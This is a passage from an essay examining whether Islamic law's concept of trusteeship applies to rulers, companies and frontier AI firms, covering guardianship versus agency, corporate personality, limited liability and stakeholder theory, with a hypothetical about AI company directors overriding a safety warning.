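| Must the townspeople agree? | No. He decides what benefits them, though he has no authority to grant a harmful lease. | Yes, at least to his having the power to grant leases. A lease outside his powers does not bind them. |
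| Can they remove him? | Not by themselves. A judge may remove him if he proves untrustworthy. | Yes. A principal may dismiss his agent without proving fault. |
| What may they ask to see? | Little while he is in charge. The full reckoning comes when he hands over the property. | The terms of the lease and what became of the rent, whenever they ask. |

A guardian has to account for the guardianship when the orphan grows up. Applying this rule to politics is a problem because a town never comes of age, so a ruler who is its guardian can put off the accounting indefinitely.

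Sunni jurists did not give the public all the powers that a principal has over an agent. They generally held that nobody could depose a caliph who had done nothing to forfeit his office, and they were vague about who would act if he had. Patricia Crone, a historian of early Islam, regretted that Sunni thinkers never took the short step of setting up independent councils that could declare a ruler's decisions illegal and block them. Fadel replies that historians may have overlooked cruder institutions that partly served this purpose. His example is the *mazalim* tribunals, which heard complaints against officials and returned property that they had misappropriated. The tribunals support his point about remedies, but rulers established them, and recovering property from a governor is much less than being able to question how he governs. Al-Sarakhsi's rule on public property is better evidence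 for Fadel, because it lets people object on behalf of the public.

### The dispute over Egypt's coup

Fadel presented his agency theory at a colloquium in February 2013, while Egyptians and Tunisians were arguing about new constitutions. Constitutional Transitions' *Mohammad Fadel Explores the Idea of Islamic Public Law at CT Colloquium* (2013) reports his view that it could create common ground between Islamist and secular parties. On 3 July that year, the Egyptian army overthrew Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. He was the only president Egyptians had freely elected. Ali Jumu'a, who had recently been Egypt's Grand Mufti, the state's senior issuer of fatwas, defended the coup. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a scholar with a large international following and close ties to the Brotherhood, condemned it.

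Both men were Sunni scholars who wanted religion to guide the state. Fadel (2016), in *Islamic Law and Constitution-Making*, traces their disagreement to two ideas of religious knowledge. Traditionalist scholars, especially those around al-Azhar, Egypt's leading centre of Islamic learning, believe that people can acquire it properly only within a tradition of teachers. They see religion as standing outside the state and directing it through a pious autocrat who cooperates with them. The Brotherhood and its supporters believe that anyone who works hard enough can acquire religious authority, so a democracy can be religious if its citizens are. Fadel finds support for both positions in the Sunni tradition.

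Connecting these positions with guardians and agents requires a further inference, but they fit fairly closely. If only a trained few can know what is good for the community, most people are in something like the orphan's position, and what matters is that their ruler is pious and takes good advice. If ordinary citizens can know it, they are competent principals, and an army that removes the agent they elected has made a decision that belonged to them. Fadel's agency theory plainly favours the second view.

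In *Understanding the Discourse of ʿAlī Jumʿah on the Military Coup*, Muzakkir also gives doctrine a large role, arguing that religious scholars' attachment to one current of premodern political thought contributed to the failure of Egypt's move to democracy. A less flattering explanation is that al-Azhar sided with whoever held military power, as scholars had also done in the late Middle Ages. Al-Qaradawi is not a clear example of acting on principle either, since he backed most of the Arab uprisings of 2011 but dismissed Bahrain's as sectarian. The episode is therefore better evidence that Sunni scholars can defend both models than that the models caused anyone to act.

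The most explicit modern defence of guardianship is Shi'i. In lectures in 1970, Ruhollah Khomeini, who led Iran's revolution in 1979, argued that jurists should govern in the absence of the hidden imam. This doctrine is called *wilayat al-faqih*, the guardianship of the jurist. Khomeini said that the guardian of a nation has the same duty and position as the guardian of a minor.

### From a ruler to a state

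Arabic writers often call whoever holds political authority the *wali al-amr*, roughly the person in charge of a matter. A child's legal guardian has the same title. The political scientist Nathan Brown (2020), in *Who or what is the wali al-amr*, points out that the term's political meaning has changed greatly with little notice. It used to refer to a ruler, but now it often refers to a modern state, with its ministries, courts and central bank.

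Brown noticed the problem while translating a 1996 judgment of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court. The education minister had banned the full face veil in schools, and a father sued after two of his daughters were expelled. He could bring the case because he was their *wali al-amr*, or guardian. The court ruled against him because, where Islamic law is open to interpretation, the *wali al-amr*, this time meaning the political authorities, may enforce the reading that best suits society. The judges seem to use the phrase at different points for the ruler, the minister, parliament, the court itself or the whole state, but they never specify which they mean.

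In a fatwa issued at the end of 2017 against trading in Bitcoin, Egypt's mufti similarly treated issuing currency as a duty of the *wali al-amr*. Classical jurists meant a ruler by this term, but the mufti was defending a central bank and a regulatory system. He did not explain how the ruler's role had passed to these institutions.

Treating the state as a trustee in the ruler's place is a large precedent for moving a trust from a person to an institution, since it covers most of what modern governments do. But the change came through usage, and nobody seems to have argued for it, so jurists have no reasoning to apply to other kinds of institution. The state also took over the ruler's work of running courts and issuing money, which gave it a claim to his title that few other bodies could make.

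Brown thinks that the old vocabulary also has a drawback. Jurists spent centuries discussing when and how to correct a ruler who does wrong, but they did not discuss votes of confidence or judicial review. Asking whether a ruler is just makes sense when the ruler is a person, but it is less useful for a ministry, where so much depends on who may decide what and who can overrule them. In 2016, for example, Saudi Arabia changed its regulations so that the religious police could no longer detain people and had to report offences to the ordinary police instead. This mattered a great deal to anyone they might have stopped in the street, but it changed no point of Islamic jurisprudence.

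Brown suggests that believers could develop an Islamic ethics of public administration for the individuals who work inside a state. This would keep the tradition's focus on persons without assuming that it extends easily to institutions. It would leave open whether the institution itself has duties to anyone.

### What might make a ruler a trustee

The sources suggest four possible grounds for the ruler's trust: appointment, holding what is not one's own, effective control over people, and public benefit. A caliph who came to office properly satisfies all four, so his case cannot show which of them makes his office a trust. Finding out requires looking at rulers and officials who satisfy only some.

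In al-Kasani's account, the caliph holds office as a trust because the Muslims appointed him and gave him his authority. This explanation also fits Abu Dharr, who was asking Muhammad for a post. It is harder to apply to rulers who took power by force. Al-Mawardi, the eleventh-century author of the best-known treatise on the caliphate, gave conditional recognition to governors who had seized their provinces. Ibn Jama'a, writing under the Mamluk sultans of Egypt and Syria, accepted usurpers more openly. If a usurper has the same duties as a lawful ruler, something other than appointment must create those duties. One could reply that al-Mawardi's recognition was itself a late appointment, but this works less well for the usurpers Ibn Jama'a accepted.

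Umar's remark about the treasury suggests that rulers are trustees because they hold what is not their own. This reason is the closest to private law, and it explains why a ruler may not give away public land or pardon a murderer without compensation. It covers a treasury clerk as well as a caliph. It applies less obviously to powers such as commanding an army, unless the power itself belongs to the community, as al-Kasani thought.

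Effective control is the broadest ground. In his 2019 chapter, Fadel writes that Islamic fiduciary law eventually came to require anyone who effectively controls another person to use that power for the other's benefit, across a wide variety of domains. On this view, a usurper is a trustee from the day he takes power, whether or not his title is valid. But Fadel is summarizing how a body of law developed, so a jurist who wanted to extend it by qiyas would still have to name a settled case and show that control, rather than something that usually accompanies it, was the effective cause of the ruling.

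The appeal to public benefit comes from article 58, and it may not be a ground for calling office a trust at all. The maxim limits what a ruler may do with his power, and it presupposes that his power has such limits. A baker also benefits the public, but nobody concludes that he holds his oven in trust for the town. To make public benefit a ground, one would have to argue that a ruler has power only for the public's benefit, while a baker may work for his own benefit.

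## Whether a company can be a trustee

Guardians, launderers and caliphs are human beings, who can keep a trust or betray it, but OpenAI is a company. If its power is a trust, either the company itself can hold that trust or some of the people behind it must.

### Who can owe and be owed

A company has legal personality, meaning it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Foster (2014), in *Limited Liability and Islamic Law*, compares such an entity to a character in a work of fiction whom the law has decreed to exist. If Ali and Bilal form a company called AB Limited, they change what they owe each other and what outsiders can claim from them, but they do not create a third being.

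Classical jurists used the concept of *dhimma*, a person's capacity to owe and be owed. *Rethinking the Tales of the Sharie'a* ('Arafa, 2023) quotes a description of it as an imaginary vessel for rights and obligations. A debtor who has no money still has the debt in his dhimma. Jurists distinguished the capacity to have rights and duties from the capacity to exercise them. A baby can inherit a house but cannot sell it, so a guardian acts for her. A company also needs people to act for it, but that alone would not stop it from having a dhimma.

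The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi held that only human beings have dhimma, which he tied to the trust that humanity accepts in verse 33:72. On this view, people can owe things because they can understand God's commands and take them on. According to Siddiqui and Ibrahim's *An Appraisal of the Split of the Contemporary Muslim Jurists* (2025), he also required sanity and puberty. Taken literally, that would leave orphans unable to own the property that their guardians manage, and 'Arafa notes that even an unborn child can inherit. A defender of al-Sarakhsi could answer that a baby, unlike a company, belongs to the species that accepted the trust and will normally grow into its duties.

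### Why classical law had no business corporation

Classical Islamic law recognised only natural persons. In *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law*, the economist Timur Kuran (2005) argues that Islam's early mission was to build one community, so its jurists had no use for a device that might help factions to organise. He adds that anyone who wanted to fund a lasting service, such as a school, could set up a waqf, and that waqfs absorbed resources that might otherwise have gone into a movement for corporations. *Why the Islamic Middle East Did not Generate an Indigenous Corporate Law* (Kuran, 2004) gives two further reasons: Muslim-owned firms were too small to lobby for new legal forms, and rulers saw no merchant organisations worth exploiting.

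Firms also had trouble growing. Cizakca (2011), in *Book reviews 'Timur Kuran. The long divergence'*, describes Kuran's argument that a partner's death automatically ended the partnership, and that inheritance law could then divide his share among many heirs. Successful businesses therefore rarely outlived their founders.

Foster thinks neither the Muslim world nor western Europe had a pressing need for limited liability until the nineteenth century. By then, governments were replacing Islamic commercial law with European codes. The Ottoman Commercial Code of 1850 took its types of company from French law, and Kuran dates the first mainly Muslim-owned joint-stock company in the empire to 1851.

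If jurists considered the corporation and rejected it, their silence counts against it, as some modern critics say, but that silence counts for very little if nobody asked them for a corporate form. Kuran and Foster disagree about the causes, but both their accounts make it more likely that nobody asked, at least for trading companies.

'Arafa cites the code of 1850 as a precedent to show that companies are compatible with Islamic law. The code is a poor precedent because, as Siddiqui and Ibrahim point out, it also contained articles on interest, which Islamic law forbids. The Majalla, which did draw on Hanafi law, has no provisions on corporate personality.

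### Usmani's precedents and Nyazee's objection

Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist and former judge, defends companies on better grounds. In *The Principle of Limited Liability*, a chapter available online from IslamicMarkets, he argues that classical jurists already treated several non-human entities as able to own property and owe debts.

- A waqf can own property. If its administrator buys a shop with its income, the shop does not become part of the original endowment, but the waqf owns it. Money that people donate to a mosque likewise belongs to the mosque.
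- The public treasury can owe money. Al-Sarakhsi wrote that if a ruler pays his soldiers from the alms department because the land-tax department is empty, the land-tax department owes the alms department.
- The estate of a man who died owing more than he had belongs to nobody. He is dead, his heirs rank behind his creditors, and the creditors have not yet received their shares. An executor manages it, and it pays its own expenses.

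Usmani also cites the alms tax on partners' pooled stock and the slave whose master let him trade. He then argues that limited liability follows from legal personality. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. He compares a company's liquidation to the death of an insolvent man, which also leaves some creditors unpaid.

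He calls these conclusions preliminary and would allow limited liability only for shareholders in companies that sell shares to the general public and for passive investors in private companies. Active shareholders in a private company should pay all its debts, because they can easily find out what the business is doing.

Many authorities accept some form of legal personality for companies. According to *Business Organizations under Islamic Law* (2019), the Fiqh Academy of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation accepts legal personality, though not every modern form of company. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, which issues fatwas, also cites the waqf and the treasury as analogies. But the main board of Pakistan's Islamic seminaries and the Majlis-ul-Ulama of South Africa have published books against these analogies.

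Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee, a scholar of Islamic law, argues the opposing case most thoroughly. In Siddiqui and Ibrahim's summary, he holds that classical jurists knew of legal personality but did not grant it even to the waqf or the treasury, because they required intellect for it. On his view, God gave the covenant and the trust to human beings, who cannot pass them on to something without a mind. Foster notes that Nyazee also refuses to base investors' liability on "odd precedents".

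Usmani and Nyazee both rely on al-Sarakhsi. Usmani concludes from his rule about the two departments that the treasury is a legal person, while Nyazee relies on his theory that only human beings can owe anything. Nyazee is closer to what al-Sarakhsi believed. An official can record that soldiers' pay came out of money meant for the poor, and repay it later, without supposing that a department is a person. But a later jurist may go further than al-Sarakhsi did, and the rule shows that classical law could keep a fund's debts separate from those of the man in charge.

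Nyazee's objection does not require Muslims to abolish companies. Classical jurists left rulers a flexible area of public policy (*siyasa shar'iyya*), and 'Arafa, drawing on Nyazee, suggests that modern states may recognise companies within it. He also argues that recognising them serves the public interest (*maslaha*), since no verse or hadith forbids companies and economies need them. If a company exists because a state found it useful, the state's decision falls under article 58 of the Majalla, which requires rulers to act for their subjects' benefit. A legislature would then have to show that the privileges it grants to companies benefit the public. Neither writer draws this conclusion, and the duty would fall on the legislature before it fell on any company.

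### Testing the indebted estate

If a trader dies owing 100,000 and leaves goods worth 60,000, his creditors share the 60,000, and his heirs receive nothing but do not have to pay the other 40,000. The analogy with a company works well so far, because if a company fails with the same debts and goods, its creditors also receive 60,000 and its shareholders also owe nothing.

Jurists disagree about what happens to the missing 40,000. 'Arafa reports that, for the Malikis and some Hanbalis, dhimma ends at death, debts attach to whatever property is left, and the remainder lapses, which fits Usmani's position. The Shafi'is and the other Hanbalis think that a dead man's dhimma continues until someone clears his debts. Usmani's critics similarly say that the creditors keep their claim and may collect in the next life. Creditors cannot do this with a dissolved company, so their claim to the 40,000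 disappears altogether.

Another difference does not depend on the school. If the company's shareholders took out 50,000 in dividends during its good years, they keep that money even though the creditors are not paid in full. The trader's heirs have had no such income from the business, and his creditors can take whatever he saved from his own good years, since it is part of his estate.

The trading slave, whom Usmani thinks is the closest precedent, avoids this difficulty. His master was alive, received the profits and did not have to pay the slave's debts from the master's other property. But under Hanafi law the slave himself owed the balance if he later became free, so a human being remained answerable for it.

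The analogies therefore support legal personality better than they support limited liability, and one can accept the first without the second. Foster points out that an act of 1844 let people form companies in Britain, but their shareholders did not get limited liability until 1855. British law still allows unlimited companies.

Usmani's precedents also don't establish that a company can be a trustee. They show that something other than a human being might own property and owe debts, but a human being holds the trust in each case. An administrator manages the waqf's property, the ruler manages the treasury, and an executor manages the estate. The best evidence that a company can be a trustee comes from modern practice. Islamic banks are companies, and they take customers' money as managing partners in a mudaraba, so anyone who accepts that arrangement already accepts a company as a trustee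 of money.

### Who would hold the trust

Iqbal and Mirakhor (2004), in *Stakeholders Model of Governance in Islamic Economic System*, avoid having to attribute a mind to the company. They argue that a firm has no conscience, so its managers' behaviour becomes its behaviour, and the managers must run it as a trust for everyone with a stake in it. "Managers as trustees for everyone a firm puts at risk" examines this theory. On this view, a critic can judge a firm by its managers' conduct, but it remains unclear who pays and whose conduct counts when the managers disagree.

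An imaginary AI company's safety team finds that a new model sometimes helps users break into hospital computers, and asks for two months to fix it. Five of the seven directors vote to release the model at once. The founder is not a director, but he controls the votes that elect the board, and he pressed for the release. An outside fund that owns 2 percent of the shares learns of the dispute from a newspaper. A month later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The table shows how the ordinary rules on fault and removal apply to each possible trustee.

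| Possible trustee | Who was at fault | What a remedy could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company, because the board's decision counts as its own | The company's assets and its future releases |
| The directors | The five who overrode the warning | Their own property and their seats |
| The founder | The founder, if the board was in effect following his orders | His property and his control of the board |
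| The shareholders | Those who knew of the warning and could have acted on it | Their votes and, if they lose their protection, their other property |

Making the company the only trustee is convenient because it has the most money and will still exist after the directors leave. But the five directors could then ignore a warning and keep their seats while the shareholders bear the cost. A company also cannot feel shame, which matters if amanah is partly a virtue.

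The directors best fit the classical idea of a trustee because they had authority over the release and knew about the danger, like the depositary who could have carried the goods out of a burning building. The two dissenters did not commit the same fault, though they may have had a duty to do more than vote. The founder counts as a trustee alongside the directors only while he controls them. Starting the company does not make him a trustee of what other people do with it after he has gone.

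The responsibility of shareholders is harder to determine. They own the company, so one could treat the directors as their agents and hold the shareholders responsible as principals. But the fund with 2 percent could not have stopped the release, and it learned of the objection only afterwards. A trustee is liable for his own fault, and the fund is at fault only if it neglected a chance to ask.

Most plausibly, the directors and anyone who controls them hold the trust, and the company's assets back their obligations. A waqf has a similar division between the administrator and the endowment. Siddiqui and Ibrahim report the objection that company directors often own shares, while a waqf administrator does not own the endowment. A director of an AI company may therefore profit from approving a release. The managing partner in a mudaraba also has a stake in the profits, so a financial interest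 does not disqualify a trustee. However, the investor in a mudaraba agreed to the manager's share, while the hospital made no such agreement.

### Losses that owners leave with others

The English case that settled the modern doctrine shows what limited liability permits. In 1892 Salomon, a leather merchant, sold his boot business to a company whose only other shareholders were his wife and five children, with one share each. The company issued him £10,000 of secured debt. The business soon failed. A lender who had advanced £5,000 against that debt recovered his money, which left £1,055, and Salomon claimed it ahead of the ordinary creditors. The trial court held that the company was merely his nominee and that he had to pay its debts. The House of Lords reversed the decision, so Salomon took priority and the ordinary creditors got nothing.

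That result is hard to reconcile with the principle behind mudaraba, that gain goes with the risk of loss. Shareholders do bear some risk, since they may lose their whole investment. Classical partnerships similarly let passive investors shield their personal assets, but the active partners who ran the business carried full liability, as Cizakca notes in summarising Kuran. A modern company may have nobody who both runs the business and carries that liability.

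The Fiqh Academy allowed limited liability in a 1992 resolution because people who deal with such a company know about the limit and so are not deceived. This reasoning is fair for suppliers. Foster adds that sensible businesses check a customer's credit, and that banks usually make the owner of a small company guarantee its loans. But the hospital never dealt with the AI company and had no chance to ask for a guarantee. Foster recognises a version of this problem in discussing the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in India, after which critics objected that a group of companies can confine liability for such harm to one member.

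If an AI company with assets of $20 billion is at fault for $50 billion of damage, the injured people bear at least $30 billion of it, although a trustee at fault is supposed to compensate for the whole loss. Removing the directors' protection would satisfy that principle, but seven directors are unlikely to have $30 billion. Compulsory insurance would do more for the injured people. On its own, limited liability lets owners keep the gains from a risk while outsiders bear part of the losses. It can be compatible with a trust if it protects investors who were not at fault and somebody else covers the outsiders' losses.

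### Companies that Muslims do not run

Iqbal and Mirakhor hold managers to the standards "expected from a Muslim", but most frontier AI companies do not have Muslim managers. Classical jurists agreed that God calls everyone to faith, but disagreed about whether he also addresses the detailed rules, such as those on prayer and fasting, to unbelievers.

Most Shafi'is, and many Malikis and Hanbalis, said that a non-Muslim is bound by the duties of Islamic law. They cited verses 74:42–44, in which people in hell explain that they did not pray or feed the poor. The Hanafis of Central Asia disagreed, because prayer without faith is invalid and a convert does not have to make up the prayers he missed before converting. The disagreement was mainly about punishment in the next life. According to al-Sarakhsi, nobody disputed that the rules on commercial dealings covered non-Muslims. Trusteeship belongs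 with those rules, so the dispute is less of an obstacle to treating a non-Muslim as a trustee than it first appears. However, al-Sarakhsi was writing about people who lived under Muslim rule and had accepted its courts, and neither condition applies to a company in San Francisco.

The duty to return a trust does not depend on the religion of either side. The Qur'an holds non-Muslims to this duty. Verse 3:75 says that some of the People of the Book, mainly Jews and Christians, would return a heap of gold left in their care, while others would not return a single coin unless the owner stood over them. It condemns the second group for claiming that they owe nothing to outsiders. Muslims have the same duty to non-Muslims. Early biographies report that when Muhammad fled Mecca in 622, he left his cousin Ali behind to return deposits to their owners, many of whom were pagans hostile to him.

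A jurist in Cairo may conclude that the five directors betrayed a trust, and Muslim customers, employees and investors may act on his opinion, but the directors do not have to obey it. They are bound only by an authority they are subject to, such as a contract they signed or a statute in a country where they do business. Saudi Arabia, for example, could require AI companies to disclose safety objections before selling their models there, and the requirement would apply to directors of every religion.

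An executive who is not a Muslim could make a strong objection that it is unfair to judge her for forgetting that God owns all wealth. Her objection would be much weaker if she were accused of hiding a safety report from people who relied on her, since most people would call that a betrayal whatever they believe about God.

### Muslim investors

Gulf governments have invested in frontier AI companies. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's October 2024 round. Either fund may have bought or sold shares since, so these purchases do not establish the size of its current stake. Gulf states also own AI developers outright, which raises a separate question about state power (see "Whether frontier AI companies have power of that kind").

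A Muslim investor has duties that do not depend on whether Anthropic or OpenAI accepts Islamic law. Verse 5:2 forbids believers to help one another in sin and aggression, and an investor who knowingly funds serious harm arguably violates it. The officials of a sovereign fund have a further duty because they manage public money, which Umar compared to an orphan's property. They are trustees in an old and fairly uncontroversial sense, even if the AI company is not.

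But they hold that money for their own citizens, and a fund that earned a high return might satisfy this duty without considering a hospital in another country. The verse on aggression isn't limited to citizens, so it protects outsiders more than the trust over public money does. In the imaginary case, a fund that heard about the safety team's objection before the vote could have asked the board to wait. If the board refused, the fund could sell its shares, but the buyer would own the same 2 percent and the company would still release the model.

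## Managers as trustees for everyone a firm puts at risk

In the usual British and American view, shareholders control a company, managers owe loyalty only to them, and the aim is to increase their wealth. Supporters of stakeholder theory want managers to serve employees, customers, suppliers and others with a stake in the firm as well, but they have struggled to explain why managers owe these people anything beyond what they bargained for. Iqbal and Mirakhor, who worked at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, think Islamic law provides the explanation. They argue from property and contracts, so they do not need to show that a company resembles a ruler.

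### From property to stakeholders

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God owns everything, and people hold property in trust from him.
2. God created the earth's resources for people collectively, so the community keeps a prior claim on them even after an individual has made something out of them.
3. People must keep their contracts, including the unwritten ones that come with belonging to a society.
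4. A firm therefore has obligations to anyone whose rights its actions put at risk, and its managers must run it as a trust for all of them.

Iqbal and Mirakhor take God's ownership from verse 57:7, which makes an owner answerable only to God. The community's prior claim is meant to make owners answerable to other people too. Verse 2:29 tells people that God created everything on earth for them, and verse 4:5 tells them not to hand "your" property to the foolish. Because both verses address a group, Iqbal and Mirakhor infer that resources belong first to the group. Someone who works on a resource gains priority in using the product, but other people keep their rights in it. He may not waste it or alter it in a way that harms a neighbour. If he cannot use it properly, the authorities may take it from him. There is no limit on his wealth, and once he has met his obligations nobody may seize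 it.

The grammar is weak support for this argument, since a teacher can tell a class to look after "your books" without making the books common property. Verse 4:5 also appears among the rules on orphans, so it may be about the property of individual children. The duties themselves are easier to defend, because the alms tax and the ban on harming a neighbour have their own basis in Islamic law.

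Iqbal and Mirakhor cite the command in verse 5:1 to fulfil contracts. A wage agreement is an explicit contract. Their examples of implicit contracts are a firm's commitment to the town around it, its promise of continuing service to customers, and job security for its employees. Economists already knew that businesses depend on implicit contracts and can break them without going bankrupt. Iqbal and Mirakhor argue that a Muslim is still bound by them and has a strong motive to keep them, because he will answer for them after death.

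The idea of an implicit contract works well for a town whose people bought houses because a factory encouraged them to expect work, but less well for strangers. If a company damages the computers of a hospital on another continent that it has never dealt with, calling their relationship an implicit contract only renames the ordinary duty not to harm people.

Iqbal and Mirakhor define a stakeholder as anyone whose property rights a firm's actions put at risk, intentionally or not. They report that most jurists treat rights as a kind of property, since people can possess and benefit from them, so anyone who threatens a person's rights threatens his property. In support of their definition, they quote Muhammad's saying that a Muslim is someone "from whose hand others are safe".

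The definition resembles one the management scholar Max Clarkson proposed in the 1990s. It is narrower than the classic definition by R. Edward Freeman, who counted anyone who could affect a firm's goals or be affected by them. Freeman would count a newspaper that criticises a bank as a stakeholder, but Iqbal and Mirakhor would do so only if the bank threatened the newspaper's rights.

### What is left of the managers' duty

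Iqbal and Mirakhor say that managers must run the firm as a trust for all stakeholders, but they appear to retract this a page later. They write that an Islamic government should incorporate all stakeholders' rights into managers' fiduciary duties, then say two sentences later that doing so would be "counter-productive" and lead to worse results. They also waver on participation. When discussing property, they find that Islamic principles clearly justify including stakeholders in decisions, but in their conclusion they say that stakeholders need not take part as long as sound institutions protect their rights.

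An editing error may explain the clash over managers' duties, but the resulting theory would depend on which sentence was corrected. The most coherent version comes from an earlier passage, where Iqbal and Mirakhor say that an Islamic firm's purpose is to maximise profits and returns to investors, provided that it does not violate the property rights of anyone it deals with, directly or indirectly. Managers therefore work for the investors within limits that protect everyone else. Most of that protection comes from outside the firm. Consumers, for instance, may get more protection from warranties, safety laws and the right to sue than from a seat on the board. Iqbal and Mirakhor would add a system-wide board of scholars (see "Sharia supervisory boards and what they show about oversight").

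On this version, "trust" is too strong a word for what managers owe to most stakeholders. A driver must not run over pedestrians, but she is not their trustee, so she does not have to drive where they want to go or explain her route to them. An orphan's guardian has to manage the property for the child's good and account for it at the end. The managers would be trustees for the investors and would owe everyone else what the driver owes pedestrians.

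### Managers as agents of the people who supplied the money

The classical rules on private trusts point to much the same result. A manager who trades with other people's money is their agent or their partner in a mudaraba, and he is their trustee because they entrusted the money to him. If he gave some of it to a struggling town without their permission, he would be overstepping, however good the cause, and would have to replace it. This narrower reading is an inference from those rules. Its main advantage is that it identifies who can question and dismiss the manager.

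Even on the narrow reading, in which managers are trustees only for those who supplied the capital, an Islamic bank's managers are trustees for some customers as well as for shareholders. Alatassi and Letza (2018), in *Best practice in bank corporate governance*, quote a definition of Islamic banks in which depositors are treated "as if they were shareholders" and share in profits and losses. But *Financial Fiduciary Governance* points out that people with unrestricted investment accounts share risks with the shareholders and have no vote. An Islamic bank that favoured its shareholders over these customers would breach that trust.

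Hamid (2016), in *The Islamic Financial Intermediation Model and the Stakeholder Paradigm of Governance*, takes the idea of supplying capital much further by borrowing the concept of "opportunity capital" from the business ethicist Eugene Schlossberger. On this view, society provides every business with roads, schools, policing and a monetary system, so it is a kind of shareholder, and managers owe it the same loyalty they owe investors. Hamid thinks this obligation grows with the amount of opportunity capital a business uses.

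The public is only loosely comparable to an investor in a mudaraba, who hands over a known sum on agreed terms and can ask for it back. The public never agreed terms for the use of its roads, and businesses already pay taxes towards them. Hamid's argument would also cover other businesses, such as a bakery. It would apply specifically to AI companies only if someone showed that they draw on much more of society's capital than other businesses do.

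Scholars who agree about whom managers serve can still disagree about how closely to watch them. Agency theorists assume that managers put their own interests first unless someone monitors them or pays them to do otherwise. Alatassi and Letza report that some writers on Islamic banks prefer stewardship theory, whose starting assumption is that managers can be trusted, because in Islam everyone in the bank is a steward. The early authorities made launderers pay for missing cloth, so they would probably have agreed with the agency theorists.

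### Consultation and the unity of God

Choudhury and Hoque (2006), in *Corporate governance in Islamic perspective*, start from the unity of God (tawhid) rather than property. They infer that knowledge is also a unity and that the parts of a well-ordered world support one another. They cite Qur'an 51:49, in which God creates everything in pairs. In their account, people discover how things fit together through consultation (shura), and their preferences move towards agreement as they talk.

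They write the firm's objective as a function:

W(X, P)[≥(Θ)]

W is social welfare, X is market conditions such as prices and quantities, and P is policies such as openness or the wages a company agrees to pay. The symbol ≥ stands for the participants' preferences, and Θ for the shared knowledge they have reached by consulting. As Choudhury and Hoque describe it, a conventional firm has to give up some of one goal to get more of another, while in an Islamic firm consultation reshapes preferences until social and private goals reinforce each other. The Islamic firm is ultimately judged by social welfare instead of shareholders' wealth, and representatives of the community join the shareholders in the consultation.

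Choudhury and Hoque therefore give outsiders the seats that Iqbal and Mirakhor think unnecessary. But the formula does not show that goals will stop conflicting, because it assumes that preferences respond to consultation in the right way. If a factory can afford either a dividend or a replacement for a leaking tank, discussion may persuade the shareholders to give up the dividend, but they will still be poorer. The paper also reports that the average return on equity at nine Islamic banks rose from 10.71 percent in 1990–94 to 14.13 percent in 1994–98, but this is evidence only of a benefit to shareholders.

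Their legal definition of the firm is also much more traditional than their account of its purpose. They define an Islamic firm as a legal entity of shareholders who own it in proportion to their shares, made valid by mudaraba and partnership contracts. The community would take part in decisions but is not a party to those contracts, so the contracts alone would give it no ground for complaint if the directors stopped inviting it.

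### Serving everyone and answering to no one

A chief executive can say that she closed a loss-making factory for the shareholders, or that she kept it open for the workers. If both excuses are acceptable, neither group can show that she betrayed a trust. This is the standard objection to making managers serve everyone, and it also applies to consultation. When participants decide by consensus, they all share responsibility equally, which can leave nobody in particular to blame.

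Classical law could handle trustees with many beneficiaries. A waqf administrator may serve all the poor of a town. The executor of an indebted estate must pay creditors before heirs, and an official who distributes alms must treat equal need equally. In each case, a rule decides who comes first or forbids favouritism. Iqbal and Mirakhor do not supply such a rule for a company's stakeholders. Alatassi and Letza describe one that the economist Michael Jensen suggested, under which managers should look after every group as far as this raises the firm's value in the long run. That gives managers a single measure but leaves out people whom the company can harm without losing money.

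American lawyers have debated a more limited proposal by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, that the law should treat large technology companies as "information fiduciaries". His best-known critics, Khan and Pozen (2019), summarise his argument in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. By their account, Balkin argues that the law already imposes special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on doctors, lawyers and accountants, and that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe similar duties to their users because they collect people's personal data.

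Khan and Pozen reply that the proposal would solve little and that, where it did help, it would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, weaken basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes this criticism and defends the model against it. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, sides with the critics and finds the model's supporters vague about how a company could reconcile its duties to shareholders and users.

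The conflict with shareholders seems manageable. The directors of a bank that looks after pension savings must ensure that it meets its duties to clients, and the shareholders receive what it earns while doing so. This works because the law specifies what the bank owes and to whom. Unlike a duty to everyone about everything, Balkin's proposal is also specific, since it covers only users and mainly their data. Even under his proposal, though, a company that makes its money by analysing and selling personal data has more reason to betray its users than a doctor has to betray her patients.

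Khan and Pozen's other worry is more damaging to the idea of companies as trustees. They fear that the fiduciary label encourages complacency about the power of online platforms and leads people to give up too early on stronger public regulation. The Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, appeared to endorse the proposal after Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it. A company can gain a good deal from accepting a respectable title if nobody can check how it behaves, though Zuckerberg's approval doesn't prove that the duties would be weak. An AI company might likewise welcome the title of trustee, especially since Islamic private law excuses trustees from paying for accidents.

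### What charities and banks do in practice

A theory that depends heavily on managers' consciences should work best where managers share the faith behind it. Much of the writing on Islamic banks concerns how they should behave. Alatassi (2025), for instance, compares governance codes in Britain, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia to design a framework that reconciles maximum profit with the ethical demands of Islamic finance.

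Abdullah and Asutay (2021) write in *Constituting Islamic Corporate Governance Theory through Islamic Moral Economy* that Islamic banks have neglected their ethical and social aims. By their account, when the banks began to grow quickly in the late 1990s, nobody had worked out how to put Islamic moral principles into practice. The banks adopted conventional economics instead and came to resemble conventional banks. Abdullah and Asutay base this judgement on earlier criticism, some of it by Asutay, and do not measure how any particular bank treated its customers or neighbours.

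The best evidence on behaviour comes from charities. For *Ethical Governance*, Ghafran and Yasmin (2019) interviewed five trustees and nine senior managers of Muslim charities in the United Kingdom between 2011 and 2013. In early 2013 they also sent a questionnaire to 332 Muslim charities with incomes above £100,000, and 75 replied.

The interviewees showed a great deal of personal conscience and expected to answer to God for how they used donors' money. One trustee drove a £1,000 Peugeot so he could spend more on orphans. A manager described lying awake over whether pulling out of a contract was right for the charity or only what he wanted.

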